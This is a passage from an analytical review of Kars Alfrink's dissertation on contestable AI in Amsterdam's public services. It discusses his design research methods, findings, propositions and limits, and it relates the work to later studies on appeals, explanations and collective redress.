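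The workshops also did not stage the kind of conflict the theory describes. Each group consisted of colleagues who, as Alfrink notes, generally shared a similar outlook. No hosts, neighbours or housing inspectors took part. The study is a good source of ideas for contestable systems, but it cannot show that the Arena metaphor made the designs more contestable. The workshops showed that designers who have just heard about the Arena may still propose scoring an entire city.

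### What plain facts can do

Alfrink and colleagues end by recommending that designers embrace the Arena, oppose the Sovereign and consider the Black Box insufficient. They criticise the Black Box for implying that more information could settle political questions, and they link its explanations to deliberative democracy, in which, they say, facts and reason are enough to make a case.

But people often need facts in order to object. One participant imagined someone spending a year proving that she lived at number 1A and not 1B. She needs to see which address is in the file, not a justification of the 30-night limit, which she doesn't dispute. Two of the designs explicitly made explanations the starting point for an objection, so a mechanism that the researchers assign to the Black Box can also be the first step in the Arena. Alfrink himself holds that contestability requires transparency.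 *Two Means to an End Goal*, for which he and others interviewed 14 experts, distinguishes between descriptive and normative explainability, which allows for both facts and justifications.

The association with deliberative democracy is also unfair to deliberative democrats, who want citizens to give each other reasons as well as facts. Alfrink asks for much the same when he requires officials to justify their decisions and answer objections. In his conclusion, he agrees with the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that making AI development more democratic takes deliberation over justifications as well as participation. His test for autonomy, whether people could accept a system as a fair term of social cooperation, uses the language of John Rawls, another of the philosophers Mouffe argues against.

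The two traditions differ most over what should happen once the reasons are known. If the woman at 1A shows that the city has the wrong address, everyone can agree to cancel the fine. But if she thinks 30 nights is too few and her neighbour thinks it is too many, no explanation will settle the disagreement, and Mouffe's advice to keep the rule open to challenge is more useful.

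## What can be learned by designing things, and where does the evidence stop?

The researchers used the charge point, the film and the infographic to start conversations, which they then analysed. Alfrink calls this constructive design research, meaning research that produces knowledge mainly by making things. It suits his subject because people have little to say about a system that does not yet exist unless someone shows them what it might look like.

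### Prototypes and films as instruments

Alfrink places his work between two of the several modes of design research, "field" and "showroom." In the field mode, researchers take a prototype to people and study how they make sense of it. The showroom mode is closer to art and social criticism, and its designers make a familiar development look strange so that an audience will think about where it could lead.

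The charge point belongs to the field mode. The replica could not charge a car, but that did not matter because the team wanted to know what drivers made of transparency. Members of the industry project also used the sessions to learn whether the screen was useful and easy to use. This makes some results ambiguous, because a driver who complains of too much text may be objecting to transparency or just to that particular screen.

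The film leans towards the showroom approach to design research. The filmmaker used a collage style partly because it could show complicated events cheaply and made the scenes feel slightly off. The team judged the film by whether viewers engaged with it thoughtfully, and one civil servant praised it for making up for a lack of imagination in discussions of the subject. This suggests the film worked well as an interview prompt, but it doesn't show whether the imagined system would work.

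Alfrink's film belongs to the tradition of speculative design, but it proposed a solution, and the civil servants' objections to it became data for solving a practical problem. He therefore finds it unhelpful for research to say, as people often do, that speculative design raises questions while ordinary design solves problems. He prefers the design theorist Matt Malpass's view that the function of speculative objects is to make people reflect on how products shape their behaviour.

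The infographic is the hardest to describe as just an instrument, because the team set out to evaluate both it and the metaphor it conveyed. Alfrink reports that the designers generally found it useful, flexible and easy to learn, but the published analysis does not cover their assessment.

Alfrink wants this work to produce what design researchers call generative intermediate-level knowledge. It is intermediate-level because it lies between a single product and a general theory, and generative because it gives designers a starting point without dictating the result. For example, the advice to let people correct their data applies to far more than one parking website, but designers still decide whether people do so on a screen, by phone or at a desk. The test of this knowledge is whether other designers can make something good with it, which takes longer to find out than whether they understand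 it.

### From transcripts to themes

As a contextualist, Alfrink holds that knowledge comes from particular situations, reflects the researcher's position and remains provisional. As a critical realist, he also holds that a real world exists behind people's accounts, though researchers have only partial access to it. He can therefore treat a civil servant's statement that pilots take years to reach daily use both as one department's view and as evidence of how the city works.

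His main method, reflexive thematic analysis, fits these commitments. Researchers label passages of a transcript with codes, then build themes from the codes. A code may record what someone said outright or an assumption behind it. The researchers treat their own judgement as the main tool and do not claim that the themes existed in the data before they interpreted it. In most of the studies, the team built its themes up from the transcripts. For the workshops, they also used theory from the start, which made it easier to connect the designs to political ideas but also easier to find the ideas they were looking for.

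The team used several checks:

- **Several coders.** Colleagues coded part of the material. In this method, a second coder helps the first to question his reading, and the team does not use the comparison to measure agreement.
- **Member checking.** For the film and the workshops, the team checked its analysis with participants. In the charge-point study, Alfrink went over the codes and themes with the commercial partners, who could correct mistakes but also had a stake in the project.
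- **Preregistration.** The team registered its plans for the film interviews and the workshops. It later narrowed the workshop study to the metaphor and the designs, and disclosed the change.

In an experiment, preregistration stops researchers from changing a prediction after seeing the results. It is less useful for these studies because they made no numerical predictions that could fail, but it does let readers see that the workshop study began with a broader aim.

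These methods are good at finding problems, and they don't need a representative sample to do so. One driver who mistakes a rule for a button shows that the screen can mislead people, and one official who describes a three-year contract identifies an obstacle a designer might never have thought of.

The same methods cannot show how common a view is. In the film study, nine civil servants raised citizens' ability to contest a system, while five raised the shortage of time and money. These counts do not show that money is the smaller obstacle. The team chose the first five people to interview, asked them to suggest others, and stopped when further interviews produced little that was new. This is a sensible way to collect a range of problems, but the counts depend on who knew whom and what came up in conversation.

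### What Alfrink concludes

Alfrink draws on all four studies to answer his main research question. He concludes that, besides being transparent, public bodies should let people dispute a system before and after its launch, monitor disputes for problems that affect whole groups, and rely on elected representatives as well as direct participation. He adds that designers can find further improvements by thinking of a system as an arena.

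A parking authority that requires an official to answer drivers has, by definition, made its system more contestable. But none of the four studies measured whether drivers use this opportunity, whether officials change the right decisions, or whether fewer people pay wrongful fines.

For research on autonomy, Alfrink suggests that the test of whether people could reasonably endorse a system could also help them build an appeal. An online form might turn each part of the test into a question, such as whether the system had used information the person was not responsible for. This could help people who feel a decision is unfair but do not know how to argue against it.

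Alfrink's advice to governments is more ambitious. He wants cities to use complaints and appeals for quality control, not only to satisfy legal requirements. He adopts the idea, from research by Vaccaro and colleagues on appeals against algorithms, that people should be able to contest a system through the same channel that delivers its decisions. He also suggests mediation to keep disputes out of court and advises against technologies that make failures costly or changes expensive.

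Alfrink argues that much research on participation in AI neglects elected institutions, because it deals with private platforms or with places where those institutions have weakened. In the Netherlands, he would invest in politicians' knowledge, time and resources so that they can take the initiative on how policy becomes software. He is also interested in people's councils, but the interviews offer no evidence on whether they would do better than elected politicians.

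Alfrink recommends that designers take on a new role as "stewards" who stay with a project after the pilot. He also suspects that practical instructions work better when they come with a guiding idea, such as the Arena, though he calls this an intuition. He urges designers to study political philosophy as well. He thinks designers in rich countries, himself included, tend to be liberal and progressive and to assume that rational discussion is the right response to disagreement. They often ask about the ethics of a product without asking who gains power from it.

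### The ten propositions

Alfrink also defended ten short propositions, which his supervisors approved as "opposable and defendable". They are positions for debate, and he marks only propositions 7 and 8 as coming from the dissertation. Proposition 7 is that transparency is not enough to understand AI systems, because they involve connected people and things as well as internal workings. Proposition 8 is that disputes can be used to improve AI systems continuously.

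The thesis supports proposition 7 well, with argument and fieldwork. Proposition 8 is plausible, but the improvements in the film are fictional. The best real example is Amsterdam, which added human review to its parking cars after launch, but the thesis does not measure how much the change helped.

The other eight go further. The first on Alfrink's list is "Governments cannot be trusted around Artificial Intelligence (AI)", the second is that distrust of AI is productive, and the third is that democracy itself is the most responsible way to govern AI. These claims can be compatible, since people who distrust a government have good reason to want elections, courts and a right of appeal. But the studies did not test how trustworthy governments are, and in the thesis Alfrink praises the care Amsterdam takes over its pilots.

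Proposition 5 is harder to reconcile with the thesis. It calls initiatives to improve predictions of AI's social consequences "ineffectual and unproductive", but under the design framework, developers should anticipate a system's impacts before they build it. Collingridge's argument for keeping decisions reversible supports a weaker claim, that prediction is unreliable and should not be the only safeguard. That claim is compatible with the framework's advice.

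### The limits Alfrink admits

Alfrink acknowledges that almost all the fieldwork took place in or concerned Amsterdam, a city with a fairly mature digital policy and an engaged population. Participants tended to be well-off and highly educated. He found it easier to recruit mid-level officials than executives or frontline staff, and hardest to reach people whom a system affects only indirectly. These gaps matter because they leave out people who may find it hardest to complain.

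Alfrink also regrets that the studies were short, and would like researchers to follow a system throughout its life and bring together people with opposing interests. Researchers cannot learn from an early concept, for example, whether officials will grow tired of answering objections or whether a supplier will refuse to change its software.

Alfrink proposes three directions for future work. One would connect explanations, officials' discretion, and citizens' daily lives in the city. Another would involve citizens in the technical work of machine learning, beyond the usual discussion of requirements at the start, and in making the policies that such systems will carry out. The third would look for forms of AI that need less computing power and exploit fewer workers, since a few large companies control the resources that current systems depend on. This would extend contestability from a city's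 decisions to the industry that supplies the city.

### What later research adds

In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), Yurrita Semperena, a co-author of the workshop paper, studied the people about whom systems make decisions. Interviews about the detection of illegal holiday lets showed that contesting a decision is cooperative work, because people's ability to do it depends on others, such as frontline officials and third parties. This qualifies Alfrink's starting point, a person's capacity to govern their own life. A resident may have a formal right of appeal and still need a neighbour, an advice worker or a helpful official to use it.

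In a crowdsourced study, Yurrita Semperena also found that explanations and a chance to appeal each improved people's views of how fair the information and the procedure were. The study found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. In later research, human intervention did improve perceived fairness, but people also cared about who the decision-makers were, what type of model they used and where the data came from. These results support offering appeals as well as explanations. But they concern people's reactions to scenarios, and people can find a procedure fair even if it fails to correct mistakes.

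For *Two Means to an End Goal*, which Alfrink co-wrote, researchers asked experts in AI regulation and design to sort 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions. The experts then considered a French welfare-fraud algorithm from the perspectives of a flagged claimant and the agency. They thought explanations and appeals would fail if the system's purpose was to punish people, if it singled out vulnerable groups, or if people could not find a way to object outside the courts. In those cases, individual appeals might correct some errors but leave the policy in place. The experts thought collective action, such as class actions, was more effective against a pattern of bad decisions, but that the EU had not explored it enough.

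Some of these experts had never heard the term "contestability", though they knew about appeals and redress. The idea had evidently not spread far from design research into regulation. The paper recommends more ways to resolve disputes outside court. Oddly, one of its examples is annual assessments, for which it cites the workshop study, where Alfrink and his co-authors had rejected yearly risk scores for everyone as autocratic.

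*Enabling contestation* (2026), a University of Amsterdam thesis by the legal scholar Metikoš, examines judges' use of AI and compares the EU, Brazil and China. Metikoš argues that a right to an explanation should not only be a procedural right that litigants invoke after a decision, but should also require courts to take technical and organisational measures during development so that litigants can contest the system later. This strengthens Alfrink's case for designing contestability in from the start, and his view that it requires transparency. The thesis also shows that this can be difficult, because some models are hard to explain faithfully and developers may invoke trade secrets. It supports Alfrink's principle but not its application outside court, because a litigant already has a judge and a hearing, which a driver with a parking fine usually does not.

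Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, cite Alfrink's argument that conflict can spur improvement, but put more weight on the power to force a response. They argue that the public needs the ability to organise, a separation of powers and access to independent information. They write about private companies, but their argument also applies to a city that monitors its own appeals. A parking department has reasons to classify a wrongful fine as an isolated mistake, so an ombudsperson or a residents' group should be able to examine the department's records.

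Amsterdam's parking-fine website would be a good place to test some of these claims, because drivers already use it. Alfrink describes the site but did not evaluate it. A researcher could compare how many wrongful fines the city cancelled before and after the site opened, how long it took to cancel them, and which neighbourhoods benefited. Counting successful objections would not be enough, since the number could rise either because the site made objecting easier or because the cars were making more mistakes.
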